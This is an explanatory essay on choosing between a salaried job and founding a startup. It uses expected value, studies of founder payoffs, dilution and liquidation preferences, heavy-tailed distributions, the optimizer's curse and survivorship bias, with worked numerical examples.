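# Salary or startup: expected value and career choice when a few outcomes hold most of the payoff

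## The choice between a salary and a startup, and its expected value

A startup is a young company that its founders hope will grow very fast, usually with investors' money. A founder gives up a salary from an employer for a smaller salary and a large share in a company that will probably fail. If the company succeeds, that share can be worth more than a lifetime of wages.

A common way to compare a salaried job with a startup is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A startup can have the higher expected value even though nearly everyone who founds one ends up with less money than the job would have paid. A short calculation shows both, but it is hard to follow without some idea of how founders get their money.

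### Where a founder's money comes from

Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, describe the standard deal between founders and venture capital firms, which buy shares in many young companies. The founder of a venture-backed company keeps a large part of the ownership and draws a salary below the market rate. Only founders whose companies later sell on good terms or list on a stock market get the big rewards.

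A founder's salary depends a good deal on how far the company has got. *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) used surveys of venture-backed technology companies from 2015 and 2017. Founders took an average of $85,000 a year in cash at companies with no product yet, and $165,000 at companies with a product but no revenue. Because the surveys were anonymous, the study compared different companies at different stages and could not follow each founder's pay over time. It still found pay about 42% higher at companies with a product after adjusting for the possibility that only the better companies get that far.

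More recent salary averages vary with the group surveyed. The accounting firm Kruze Consulting (2026) reports an average chief executive salary of $153,000 at startups in the earliest funding stage. The bookkeeping company Pilot surveyed 1,623 founders for its *Founder Salary Report 2026* (2026) and found an average of $118,000, with 9.1% taking no salary. Founders without outside investors averaged $88,000.

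A founder can rarely spend shares before an exit, the event that turns them into money, usually a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, assembled records of 157,669 venture-backed American companies and found that those that had exited had lasted 8.1 years on average. Allowing for the many companies still running raised the estimated average to about 16 years.

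### Dilution, and who gets money first

A founder who owns most of a company at the start will own much less of it by the exit. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), says dilution happens when a company issues new shares and the existing owners end up with a smaller percentage. Suppose a founder owns all of a company that investors value at $8 million, and the investors put in $2 million. The company is now worth $10 million, and the founder holds 80% and the investors 20%. The founder's stake is still worth $8 million, so selling shares at a fair price does not in itself make anyone poorer. But the founder now gets only 80 cents of each later dollar of growth, and the next funding round reduces that share again. After three rounds that each sell 20% of the company, the founder owns 51%.

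Actual funding rounds dilute founders more than this. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), based on the ownership records the company keeps for startups, reports that the median founding team owns about 56% after the seed round, the first substantial funding. The team owns 36% after the next round, Series A, and 16.1% at Series C. Two founders who split that 16.1% evenly hold about 8% each.

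A founder who owns a percentage of the company may also not receive that percentage of the sale price. Founders hold common stock. Investors usually hold preferred stock, which typically carries a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before common shareholders receive anything. Under the standard terms, investors get the larger of their original investment and their percentage of the price. Some negotiate for more, such as twice their investment, or their investment back plus a share of what remains. *How liquidation preferences work*, a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, uses a company in which investors put in $4 million for half the shares. The table applies the rules to that company at four sale prices.

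| Sale price | Common shareholders receive, standard terms | ...if investors first recover twice their investment | ...if investors recover their investment and also share the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 million | $1 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $8 million |

On standard terms, the liquidation preference hardly matters in a very good sale, because the investors get more by taking their half of the proceeds. In a poor or middling sale, it can determine whether the founder gets anything. Carta's *Equity rights and liquidation preferences* explains that common shareholders get nothing when the sale price is below the total that preferred shareholders invested.

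Holders of common stock can get nothing even when a company sells for a very large price. Walter-Warner (2025), in *Divvy Homes shareholders could walk away with nothing after $1B sale*, reported on a rent-to-own housing company that investors had valued at $2 billion in 2021. Its chief executive wrote to shareholders that holders of common stock, and of the special class of shares that usually goes to founders, should expect nothing, because lenders, preferred shareholders and the costs of the deal would be paid first. Divvy is an extreme case because it owned thousands of houses and owed money to lenders. A software company with few debts would have more left over at the same price. According to Front Office Sports' *FanDuel Founders Expand Lawsuit Against Board Members Who Sold Company*, the founders of the betting company allege that its board settled on a value of $559 million because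 preferred shareholders would take everything at exactly that price. The other side contests the lawsuit.

Azevedo and colleagues estimate that founders collectively had no share left in 19% of the companies that were sold or went public. Investors' contracts often give them extra shares when the company's valuation drops, and a large enough drop leaves the founders with nothing.

### The engineer's choice

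For example, an engineer with $250,000 in savings could take a job that brings in $115,000 a year after tax for eight years, or found a company and take home $60,000 a year for the same period. At the end, the founder has a 2% chance of a $25 million payoff after tax and otherwise gets nothing more. The calculation leaves out interest, and it leaves out living costs on the assumption that they are the same on both paths.

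| Path | Probability | Savings plus pay plus payoff | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 100% | $1,170,000 | $1,170,000 |
| Startup, no payoff | 98% | $730,000 | $715,400 |
| Startup, payoff | 2% | $25,730,000 | $514,600 |

The two startup rows add up to an expected value of $1,230,000. That is $60,000 more than the job's, but the startup pays less than the job 98 times in 100.

The low pay is realistic for the early years, since $60,000 is roughly what tax would leave of the $85,000 that Ewens and colleagues report for founders before a product exists. The $25 million is a big success but not a famous one. If tax takes 28%, the average rate that Azevedo and colleagues use, a founder with 8% of the company needs it to sell for about $430 million. That is close to the 90th percentile of exit values in their data, counting only companies that were worth something at the end. The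 98% has to include bankruptcies as well as founders whose companies sold at a price that went entirely to the investors.

If 100 engineers all choose the startup and their luck matches the odds exactly, 98 finish with $730,000 and two with $25,730,000. Together they have $123 million, compared with the $117 million they would have had in their jobs. The mean payoff from the startup is $123 million divided by 100, or $1,230,000, and the expected value is the mean that the probabilities imply. None of the engineers has $1,230,000. The median, the payoff that divides the lower half of the group from the upper half, is $730,000.

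Startup payoffs are skewed. Most are small or zero and a few are very large, so the mean is far above the median. Founder salaries are mildly skewed. Pilot's *Founder Salary Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of $98,000 and a median of $75,000, because a few respondents run companies that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Exit payoffs are much more skewed. Even among founders who received something, Azevedo and colleagues put the mean at $47.3 million and the median at $4.8 million.

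The word "expected" can mislead here because in ordinary speech it means something like "probable". The engineer's startup will most likely yield $730,000 and at best $25,730,000, but its expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That average is only $60,000 more than the job pays, because a 2% chance of $25 million adds $500,000 while eight years of lower pay subtract $440,000.

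### The break-even probability

Those last two numbers are all the comparison needs. The engineer's savings appear on both paths and cancel out. So does the first $60,000 of each year's pay. What remains is a swap of $440,000, which is eight years at $55,000 less, for a probability *p* of receiving $25 million. The startup has the higher expected value when

*p* × $25,000,000 > $440,000

and therefore when *p* is above 1.76%. Each percentage point of probability, up or down, moves the startup's expected value by $250,000. (That this equals the engineer's savings is a coincidence.) At 1% the startup averages $980,000, which is $190,000 behind the job. At 3% it averages $1,480,000 and is $310,000 ahead.

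The other inputs matter nearly as much. With the odds held at 2%, the payoff has to reach $22 million for the startup to break even, so a late funding round that reduced the founder's stake by 15% without raising the final price would make the job worth more on average. Interest on savings would have the same effect. The engineer in the job can save an extra $55,000 a year, and at 4% interest those deposits grow to about $507,000, slightly more than the startup's expected value of $500,000. But founders who get as far as a product usually raise their own pay. If the engineer's startup pay caught up with the job's after three years, the startup would cost only $165,000 in lost wages and the break-even probability would drop to 0.66%. A real founder can also give up early and go back to a job, which the example doesn't allow.

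The startup's higher expected value depends on the difference between a 2% and a 1.76% chance of success, and nobody knows a founder's odds that precisely. If the true success rate were 2%, even a complete record of 1,000 comparable founders would let us estimate it only to within about 0.9 percentage points either way. Judging whether the probabilities and payoffs are right mostly requires evidence about which founders were counted, what they received, and how much they resemble the engineer.

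A startup's high risk doesn't guarantee a high expected payoff. In *Startup options v. cash*, the software engineer Luu rejects the investor Paul Graham's claim that "Risk and reward are always proportionate". Investors who own pieces of many companies can spread the risk of any single one, so the market has no reason to pay extra for bearing it. Luu also asks why startups that describe their shares as worth more, in expectation, than a big company's pay don't sell those shares to investors at that value and pay the staff in cash. Luu is writing about employees, and I expect this challenge to have less force for founders, because investors use low pay partly to find out which founders believe in their own company. A founder who insisted on cash might get no investment. But the point about risk applies to founders too, so a high average has to be shown from the data each time.

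Even if the odds and the payoff were exactly as in the example, the expected value would still count every dollar equally, so the last dollar of the $25 million would count as much as one that pays the rent. Most people don't value dollars that way, and the guaranteed sum they would find as good as the gamble, called its certainty equivalent, is below the expected value, sometimes far below. They may also care about things other than money. Hall and Woodward conclude that startups attract people who mind risk less, have more savings, prefer running a company to working for one, or hold optimistic beliefs about their product. Of these traits, only optimism about the product concerns the probability of success.

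The engineer also chooses once. An investment firm that backs 100 companies with these odds, each independent of the rest, has an 87% chance that at least one pays off, and two winners are enough to make up for the other 98. The engineer cannot found 100 companies, or trade shares in this one for shares in the others. The expected value is an average over many possible careers, and the engineer will have only one of them. Better data on founders' payoffs would not settle whether that average should guide the choice.

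## What venture-backed founders receive, and how reliable the average is

Founders rarely have to publish what they earn from selling a company, so researchers estimate their payoffs from funding announcements, sale prices and stock market filings. Only companies that raised venture capital have enough of these records. The best averages therefore describe founders who had already persuaded an investor, which the engineer has yet to do.

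### The first full measurement

Hall and Woodward made the first full measurement in their 2010 paper. They used a database of 22,004 companies that had raised venture capital since 1987, from Sand Hill Econometrics, the research firm where Woodward worked. The commercial databases behind it recorded funding rounds and good sales much more reliably than closures, so the firm had searched other sources for failures. Hall and Woodward counted a company as worth zero if it had no recorded exit and had raised nothing for more than five years. This rule applied to 4,220 companies, more than the 3,352 confirmed closures.

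In an August 2008 draft, Hall and Woodward describe how they tracked the founders' share of each company through its funding rounds and multiplied what remained by the sale price or stock market value. The database did not list founders, so they counted the founders in a random sample of companies that had gone public, found an average of 2.02 per company, and used that number for the rest. Some companies were still running, and counting only the finished ones would have favored quick exits. So for each age, they compared the number of companies that had exited at that age with the number that had started early enough to do so.

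In the published paper, Hall and Woodward report that founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash at exit. Almost three quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars.

Hall and Woodward's earlier papers give different averages. *The Quantitative Economics of Venture Capital* (2007) reported $21 million, but for all the founders of a company together. The August 2008 draft has $4.4 million per founder. The published $5.8 million replaces both, though the draft's charts are still useful for the shape of the distribution. The 2.4% of companies that delivered more than $100 million to their founders accounted for 54% of all the money founders received.

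### From the value of a company to one founder's payoff

Azevedo and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 157,669 venture-backed companies founded between 1987 and 2025, and 248,454 founders. They started from PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, and filled gaps using stock prices, SEC filings and three rival databases. All their amounts are in 2025 dollars.

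They first needed each company's final value. In their data, 2,669 companies had listed on a stock market, with an average value of $1.3 billion, and 22,640 had sold or merged, with an average value of $131 million. Another 57,260 had closed or had raised no money for at least five years, which the authors count as closing. The remaining 75,100 were still running. Of the others, 31% ended with some value. Half of the companies with a known positive value were worth $40 million or less, but the mean was $283 million because the top 1% accounted for 43% of the total value.

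The paper describes the 31% as broadly in line with industry averages, citing a study of the European Investment Fund's portfolio. In that study, about two thirds of the companies returned something to investors but only a quarter returned a profit, so the 31% is close only to the profitable share. That share may be the better comparison for founders, since common stock usually gets nothing when investors lose money on a sale.

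The authors then worked out how much of each company its founders still owned. They assumed founders held 80% before the first recorded round, because friends, family and early private investors usually own some of the company by then. Each round dilutes that share, so a first investment of $2 million in a company previously worth $8 million takes the founders from 80% to 64%.

Founders lose more than this when the valuation falls, because earlier investors then receive extra shares. Suppose the company, worth $10 million after that round, needs another $4 million, and new investors value it at $4 million. Ordinary dilution would cut the founders' share from 64% to 32%. Under the paper's formula, which is the most common one in these contracts, the earlier investors' extra shares reduce it to 24%. If the new investors valued the company at $1 million, the formula would leave the founders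 with nothing. In the paper's calculation, investors also recover 1.25 times their money at the exit before founders receive anything, unless the investors' percentage of the company is worth more.

On this calculation, founders hold an average of 36% of their company when it sells or lists. Carta's median founding team holds 16.1% by Series C. Part of the difference arises because many companies sell before raising that many rounds, but the authors think 36% is probably too high. They collected 288,021 funding rounds for companies that were no longer running, and for 78,969 of them they could find neither the amount raised nor the valuation. They ignored those rounds, so the calculation leaves out some of the founders' dilution. For another 83,063 rounds, they knew the amount but had to estimate the valuation.

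The last step was to divide the founders' share among them. Companies that go public must disclose what their major shareholders own, which gave the authors the split for 1,300 companies with 2,898 founders. A quarter of these founders held all the founders' shares in their company, and 39% held none. For every company that sold or listed, the authors drew ten founders at random from this distribution and deducted tax at 28%. They had to assume that founders split the shares the same way when a company is sold as when it goes public.

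They also assume that the 39% had left early and received nothing. Ronald Wayne received almost nothing when he sold his stake in Apple for $800, but most of Facebook's five founders left before the company listed, and all of them became rich. Departed founders may have sold their shares privately or avoided the disclosure rules. The assumption affects how the money is divided among founders but not the total, which they calculate from the company data, so the average for all founders stays the same. But if all the departed founders had received something, 81% of founders would have received nothing instead of 88%, and the mean among those paid would be about $29 million instead of $47.3 million.

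Among 1,000 founders who match the final distribution exactly, about 880 receive nothing. Of the other 120, 60 get less than $4.8 million and 12 get more than $65.6 million, including one who gets more than $661 million. Together the 1,000 founders receive $5.6 billion, a mean of $5.6 million each. The top ten receive 79% of the money and the top 20 receive 89%. The other 980 average about $630,000 each, although most of them get nothing.

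The engineer's expected payoff of $500,000 is therefore a little below the average for venture-backed founders outside the top 2%. It is much lower than the average in the full data because the example has no payoffs above $25 million.

### Why the newer figures are lower

The older average of $5.8 million is about $9.2 million in 2025 dollars, so it exceeds the newer average of $5.6 million by more than it appears to before adjusting for inflation. The older average may also be what remains after discounting future money and subtracting lost salary, rather than cash at exit. Azevedo and colleagues reproduce the 2010 paper's value for a risk-neutral founder after those deductions, and it is also $5.8 million before adjusting for inflation. If the two are the same number, the average payoff before the deductions was even higher.

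| | Hall and Woodward | Azevedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22,004 | 157,669 |
| Companies with some value at exit | 50% | 31% |
| Founders who receive nothing | almost three quarters | 88% |
| Mean payoff, as reported | $5.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Mean payoff, in 2025 dollars | about $9.2 million | $5.6 million |
| Expected payoff per year of work, in 2025 dollars | about $2.4 million | about $350,000 |

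Azevedo and colleagues calculated the $2.4 million themselves from the 2010 paper's results. To test whether the later years explain the difference, they kept only companies founded between 1987 and 2008, the period that paper covers. Their yearly figure doubled to about $708,000, which is still less than a third of the $2.4 million.

They think most of the remaining difference comes from failures that the older databases missed. Korteweg and Sorensen, who also studied startup returns with Sand Hill's help, explain that this happens because valuations appear more often for companies that are doing well, so return estimates have to correct for it. For 1987 to 2008, the newer data contain 34,356 companies, about 50% more than the 2010 paper had. One of the newer databases, CB Insights, had acquired the Sand Hill data, so the newer set should include most of the older one plus many companies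 it lacked.

Among companies that exited at the same age, those founded before 1995 had much higher average values than later ones, and the gap lasted well after the internet bubble burst. The databases may have recorded mostly winners in the early years. Average values may also have really declined, if investors funded only the most promising companies in the early 1990s and many weaker ones later. The paper favors the first explanation, and the larger number of companies found for the same years supports it, but the paper does not show that the additional companies were mostly failures.

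About half of the rise in the share of founders who received nothing comes from the assumption about founders who left early. In Hall and Woodward's 2008 draft, 73% of companies paid their founders nothing. The comparable share in the newer data is 81%, and the assumption about early departures adds another seven percentage points, bringing it to 88%.

The newer estimate has its own errors, in both directions. The missing funding rounds make the average too high. When a company sold for an undisclosed price, the authors sometimes use its valuation from the last funding round, which probably also makes the average too high, since a company in trouble would have sold for less. But they infer 24,054 of the closures from five years without funding, and some of those companies may be alive and paying their founders well. They value listed companies 180 days after they go public, where the data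 allow, which omits any later gains or losses on founders' shares. Nearly half the companies had not reached any exit, and if even a few of those become worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the average will rise noticeably.

Exit payoffs also leave out salaries. Ewens and colleagues argue that the rise in founders' cash pay once a product exists reduces some of the risk they face at the start, so a founder who gets nothing at exit may have earned a decent wage for several years.

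### What the average comes to per year of work

To compare a payoff at exit with a salary, Azevedo and colleagues spread it over the years of work. They estimate that 6.2% of running companies come to an end each year, through a sale, a listing or a closure. A founder who works for a year therefore has a 6.2% chance of reaching the end in that year, and the average payoff at that point is $5.6 million:

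6.2% × $5.6 million ≈ $350,000

The unrounded figure is $350,095. A company with a 6.2% chance of ending each year lasts an average of 1/0.062, or 16.1, years, and dividing $5.6 million by that lifetime gives about the same answer.

A risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its expected value, would accept any cut in yearly pay up to that amount. The engineer would give up only $55,000, so founding a company looks far better than keeping the salary by this measure. But the same paper estimates that a moderately risk-averse founder would value the payoffs at a small fraction of their average.

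The yearly figure depends as much on company lifetime as on the payoff. Using the 8.1 years that finished companies lasted would give about $690,000 a year, but that leaves out the slow companies still running. Correcting for them cuts the figure in half. Lifetimes probably also explain much of the gap with the 2010 results. Hall and Woodward's 2008 draft has a median lifetime of a little over four years and finds that the most valuable exits came early, while the newer model's steady 6.2% exit rate implies a median of about 11 years. The two medians are not perfectly comparable, because the older model counts from the arrival of venture money and the newer one from the company's founding.

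The few largest payoffs matter more than either. If the top 1% of founders hold 79% of the money, the other 99% share the remaining 21%, an average of $5.6 million × 0.21 / 0.99, or about $1.2 million.

| Founders included | Mean payoff | Per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5.6 million | $350,000 |
| All but the top 1% | $1.2 million | $74,000 |
| All but the top 2% | $0.6 million | $39,000 |

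Without the top 1% of founders, the startup still pays more on average than the $55,000 a year that the engineer would give up, but without the top 2% it pays less. The full average is the correct expected value for a founder drawn at random from this group, because the top founders' payoffs are real and nobody can exclude them in advance. But that average depends heavily on two founders in every 100, and an error in counting or valuing them would change it more than any error about the others.

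### Heavy tails

When extreme payoffs are common enough to dominate the total, as they are here, the distribution has a heavy tail. The usual mathematical model for such a tail is the Pareto distribution. It describes only the payoffs above some threshold *m*. Of those, the share that exceed a larger amount *x* is

(*m* / *x*)^*a*

The tail coefficient, *a*, determines how quickly payoffs become rarer as they grow. For example, if *a* is 2, a quarter of the payoffs above $100 million exceed $200 million, and if *a* is 1, half do.

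The mean of the payoffs above the threshold is the threshold plus the average amount by which they exceed it. Adding up the formula over every value of *x* from *m* upward gives *m* / (*a* − 1) for that excess, as long as *a* is greater than 1. Then

mean = *m* + *m* / (*a* − 1) = *m* × *a* / (*a* − 1)

If *a* is 2, the mean is twice the threshold. As *a* falls towards 1, the mean grows without limit, so small differences in *a* near 1 change the mean a great deal.

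For company values above $1 billion, Azevedo and colleagues estimate *a* at 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.19. At 1.10, the average company above that threshold is worth $11 billion, and at 1.19 it is worth $6.3 billion. Azevedo and colleagues had only 901 companies above the threshold and say that the exact coefficient is hard to estimate. Their interval may be too narrow. The usual approximation for the standard error, the estimate divided by the square root of the number of observations, gives a range from about 1.05 to 1.19. At 1.05, the average would be $21 billion.

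The tail of individual founders' payoffs is heavier still. Above $100 million, the estimate of *a* is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. If *a* is exactly 1, each doubling of the payoff halves the number of founders who reach it. Twice as many founders then receive between $100 million and $200 million as between $200 million and $400 million, but they receive half as much each on average, so the two groups receive the same total. The same is true of the group from $400 million to $800 million and every group after that, so the sum grows without limit and the distribution has no finite mean.

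This interval is probably too narrow as well, because the simulation drew ten founders from each company, and payoffs from the same company rise and fall together. The slope of the line fitted to the paper's chart of the same tail gives another estimate of *a*, 1.09. With that value, the mean payoff for founders above the $100 million threshold would be 12 times the threshold, or $1.2 billion. The other estimate of *a*, also from a reasonable method applied to the same payoffs, implies that there is no finite mean.

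Real payoffs do have a limit, since nobody can sell a company for more money than exists. The average then depends on where the limit is. With *a* equal to 1 and any payoff above a cap *C* counted as *C*, the mean above the threshold is

*m* × (1 + ln(*C* / *m*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The percentiles that the authors report imply that about 0.8% of all founders receive more than $100 million. Everyone else contributes about $1.4 million to the overall average. With these inputs, the formula gives the following results.

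| Largest payoff allowed | Mean payoff above $100 million | Mean payoff for all founders | Per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $330 million | $4.0 million | $250,000 |
| $10 billion | $560 million | $5.8 million | $360,000 |
| $100 billion | $790 million | $7.6 million | $470,000 |
| $1 trillion | $1,020 million | $9.4 million | $580,000 |

Each time the cap rises tenfold, the average for all founders rises by $1.8 million. The reported $5.6 million corresponds to a cap of about $8 billion. In every row, 88% of founders receive nothing and the median payoff among the rest is $4.8 million. An engineer who expects AI or anything else to produce much larger companies than in the past could justify a higher average. But the whole increase would come from payoffs larger than almost all of those in the data, and the other 99% of founders would receive no more.

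### Samples that miss the largest payoffs

An average from a sample of founders is more likely to be too low than too high. Suppose a sample contains 20 founders who each had the engineer's 2% chance of $25 million. The true average payoff is $500,000. The chance that none of the 20 succeeded is 0.98^20, or 67%, so about two thirds of such samples have an average payoff of zero. The rest have an average of at least $1.25 million. The sample mean is still unbiased, which means that its average over all possible samples equals the true average.

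Larger samples fix this quickly when the largest possible payoff is $25 million, but very slowly when payoffs have a Pareto tail, because much of the mean comes from payoffs larger than any in a typical sample. With *a* = 1.1, the largest of 1,000 payoffs is typically around 530 times the threshold, and 53% of the true mean comes from payoffs larger than that. With a million payoffs, 28% of the true mean still comes from payoffs larger than the typical maximum.

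The company data show a similar gap. According to Azevedo and colleagues, the most valuable 1% of companies were worth at least $3.88 billion each. They held 43% of the total value, so their average was about $12 billion, or 3.1 times that cutoff. The Pareto formula with the paper's coefficient of 1.12 gives an average 9.3 times the cutoff. The record so far may happen to lack the rare, extremely valuable companies that would raise the average, or the real tail may become thinner at the very top, as it must at some point. With about 200 companies in that group, nobody can tell which.

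A sample that includes a very large payoff overstates the average, and by much more than a sample without one understates it. Adding one founder who received $10 billion to a sample of 1,000 others raises the average by about $10 million and leaves the median at zero. So when two studies of founders report different averages, the first thing to check is whether only one of them includes a very large payoff. The share of founders who received nothing varies much less between samples.

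### The optimizer's curse

Someone considering a startup should not adjust every estimate upward, because choosing the career with the highest estimate introduces an error of its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate, taken separately, is as likely to be too high as too low. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute.

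Their simplest example has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate contains a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. People in that position choose the best option 73% of the time, but on average they still overestimate what their choice will give them.

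The engineer faces a simple form of this problem even with only one startup idea. The engineer knows the salary almost exactly but has to guess the startup's expected value. Suppose the two are really equal, and the guess is equally likely to be $200,000 too high or $200,000 too low. If the guess is too low, the engineer stays in the job and never learns of the error. If it is too high, the engineer founds the company, expecting $200,000 more than its true expected value. So everyone who reasons this way and becomes a founder has overestimated the startup's value.

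Choosing among several ideas makes the problem worse. Suppose the engineer has ten ideas, whose true expected values typically differ from their mean by about $100,000. The engineer's estimates are typically off by $200,000, which is the effect of misjudging the probability of a $25 million payoff by only 0.8 percentage points. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best-looking idea will, on average, appear about $344,000 better than the mean of the ten but actually be about $69,000 better.

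Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the person knew about such options beforehand. For the engineer, this means moving every estimate towards the average of the ten ideas. The fraction of an apparent advantage to keep is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the engineer should keep 100² / (100² + 200²), or one fifth. One fifth of $344,000 is the $69,000. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says its author co-wrote a paper proposing much the same remedy a year after Smith and Winkler's, and that the paper has been almost entirely ignored.

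The same founders can produce both the low sample mean and the optimizer's curse. Suppose every founder in ten industries has the engineer's odds, and we record the results of 20 founders in each industry. An industry picked at random will probably show an average payoff of zero, below the true $500,000. But there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten shows a success, and the best-looking industry will then average at least $1.25 million, two and a half times the true value. Someone who studies one industry will therefore probably underestimate the payoff, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the overestimate that almost certainly comes from searching all ten for the most lucrative.

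Applying the correction to real startups requires knowing how much their true expected values differ, which the payoff data don't show. Azevedo and colleagues treat the whole spread in payoffs as luck, while accepting that founders surely differ from the start. If the differences are small, the engineer should discount a promising estimate heavily. If a few ideas are worth many times the average, the one-fifth rule discounts the most extreme estimates too much, because some of them will be correct.

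## Survivorship bias in what we see of startups

Most people who think about founding a company haven't seen payoff data like these. They know about startups from the news, books and people they have met, all of which overrepresent founders who did well. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald supposedly advised the American military to put armor where returning bombers had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The reasoning is correct, although One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, a newsletter post by a business school professor, points out that Wald's report contained only mathematics and that the famous drawing of the bomber dates from 2016.

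Survivorship bias differs from optimism. An optimistic founder may know that 98 in 100 startups fail and still expect to be one of the other two. Someone with survivorship bias may have no special hopes for their own company but thinks far more than two in 100 succeed, and would give a friend the same wrong odds. Survivorship bias also differs from the reporting bias in founder payoff data, which researchers can reduce by searching for the missing failures. Even a complete database doesn't correct the estimates of people who have only heard of its most successful companies.

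### How common success looks

Suppose 1,000 people start companies with the engineer's odds, so 20 succeed and 980 fail. An outsider has a 50% chance of hearing about each success and a 1% chance of hearing about each failure. On average, the outsider hears about 10 successes and 9.8 failures. Even if every story is accurate, just over half of the founders the outsider hears about got rich, compared with 2% of all founders.

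The 50% and the 1% matter only through their ratio, *k*, which is how many times likelier the outsider is to hear of a success than of a failure. If we write the odds as successes per failure, then

odds among the founders one hears of = true odds × *k*

Here the true odds of success are 20/980, or 0.0204, and multiplying by 50 gives 1.02. Dividing 1.02 by 50 reverses the calculation and gives 0.0204 successes per failure, so the share of all founders who succeed is 0.0204 / 1.0204, or 2%.

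The result depends heavily on *k*. The table shows what the engineer should conclude if half of the founders they have heard of succeeded.

| *k* | True success rate | Startup's expected value minus the job's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +$12,060,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | +$1,830,000 |
| 50 | 2.0% | +$50,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −$190,000 |
| 200 | 0.5% | −$320,000 |

The startup's advantage disappears when *k* reaches about 56. The engineer can't know *k* precisely enough to tell which side of 56 it falls on, and *k* differs between someone who reads the business press and someone whose friends have founded companies and failed. An impression that half of founders succeed is compatible with a true rate of 9% or 0.5%, so it is almost no help in choosing a career.

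### What successful founders seem to have in common

Missing failures also distort beliefs about why companies succeed. Suppose 50 firms are cautious and always earn 5. Another 50 are bold, and each has an equal chance of earning 30 or losing 20. The firms that lose money close.

| | Firms at the start | Average result of all firms | Firms that close | Average result of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
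| Cautious | 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bold | 50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Boldness doesn't change average earnings, but anyone who studies only the survivors will find that the bold ones earn six times as much as the others. If the losing firms had lost 60 instead of 20, the average for all bold firms would have been −15, but the survivors would have looked the same.

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that managers who learn by observing other organizations see too few failures, because many failed organizations no longer exist and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. A practice that makes results more variable can therefore look good even if it has no effect on average performance. Denrell argues that this bias favors concentrating resources over spreading them, and uninformed practices over informed ones.

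According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell thought of the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and able to win support from skeptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project costs much more if its founder refuses to give up and keeps raising money. Denrell also questions the common advice to focus on one core business, pointing to Kodak and Xerox as focused companies that did badly. Those two cases show that focus doesn't guarantee success, but they can't show that it is useless, since Denrell chose them for having failed.

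Social scientists call the mistake of choosing cases by how they turned out "selecting on the dependent variable". Farrell (2003) explains in *Selection bias* that a test of whether risk taking leads to success needs both risk takers and cautious firms, and both successes and failures. Better records of failures would fix only part of the problem. According to Krakovsky, Denrell thinks people also describe the same behavior as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't, even if they know as much about the failure as about the success.

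Writers also choose which trait to emphasize. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an invented group of 17 successes, only six of which share a certain trait. A writer who picks five of the 17 can easily end up with four that have it. They also give a real example, the claim in Malcolm Gladwell's book *David and Goliath* that a remarkably high number of successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic. That claim rests on one survey with a 7% response rate.

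The same paper tested whether such examples change what people believe. Two groups saw the same five startups, each worth over $1 billion and each with both a founder who had graduated from college and one who had dropped out. One group saw only the name of a graduate founder for each company, and the other saw only the name of a dropout founder. A third group saw no examples. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout would build such a company, for a $1 bonus if their founder succeeded. The analysis covered 1,317 people. The 857 who saw examples had all confirmed that they understood the examples were one-sided.

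Of the participants who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. Most participants in each group were at least fairly confident in their bet. The effect on a career decision could be smaller, because a forced choice between two founders can turn a slight leaning into a large difference, and because participants had nothing to lose by following the examples. But the warning clearly didn't cancel the effect of the examples.

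### Why the biggest successes can be poor guides

The founders who did best are not always the ones to learn most from. Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in a 2012 paper using simple models, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains step by step. In one model, each success makes the next more likely, as when customers choose a product because others already use it. Highly skilled people succeed often anyway, so early luck adds little to their results. Moderately skilled people gain much more from it, and there are many more of them, so they make up most of the top group.

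An invented example shows how the second most successful group of founders can be the most skilled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 founders are highly skilled. Half of each kind work in steady markets, where 80% of the highly skilled and 4% of the others sell their company for $50 million. The other half work in markets where early luck leads to further success, and 20% of the highly skilled and 10% of the others sell for $1 billion. Everyone else gets nothing.

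| Sale price | Founders | Highly skilled | Share highly skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| $50 million | 58 | 40 | 69% |
| Nothing | 887 | 50 | 6% |

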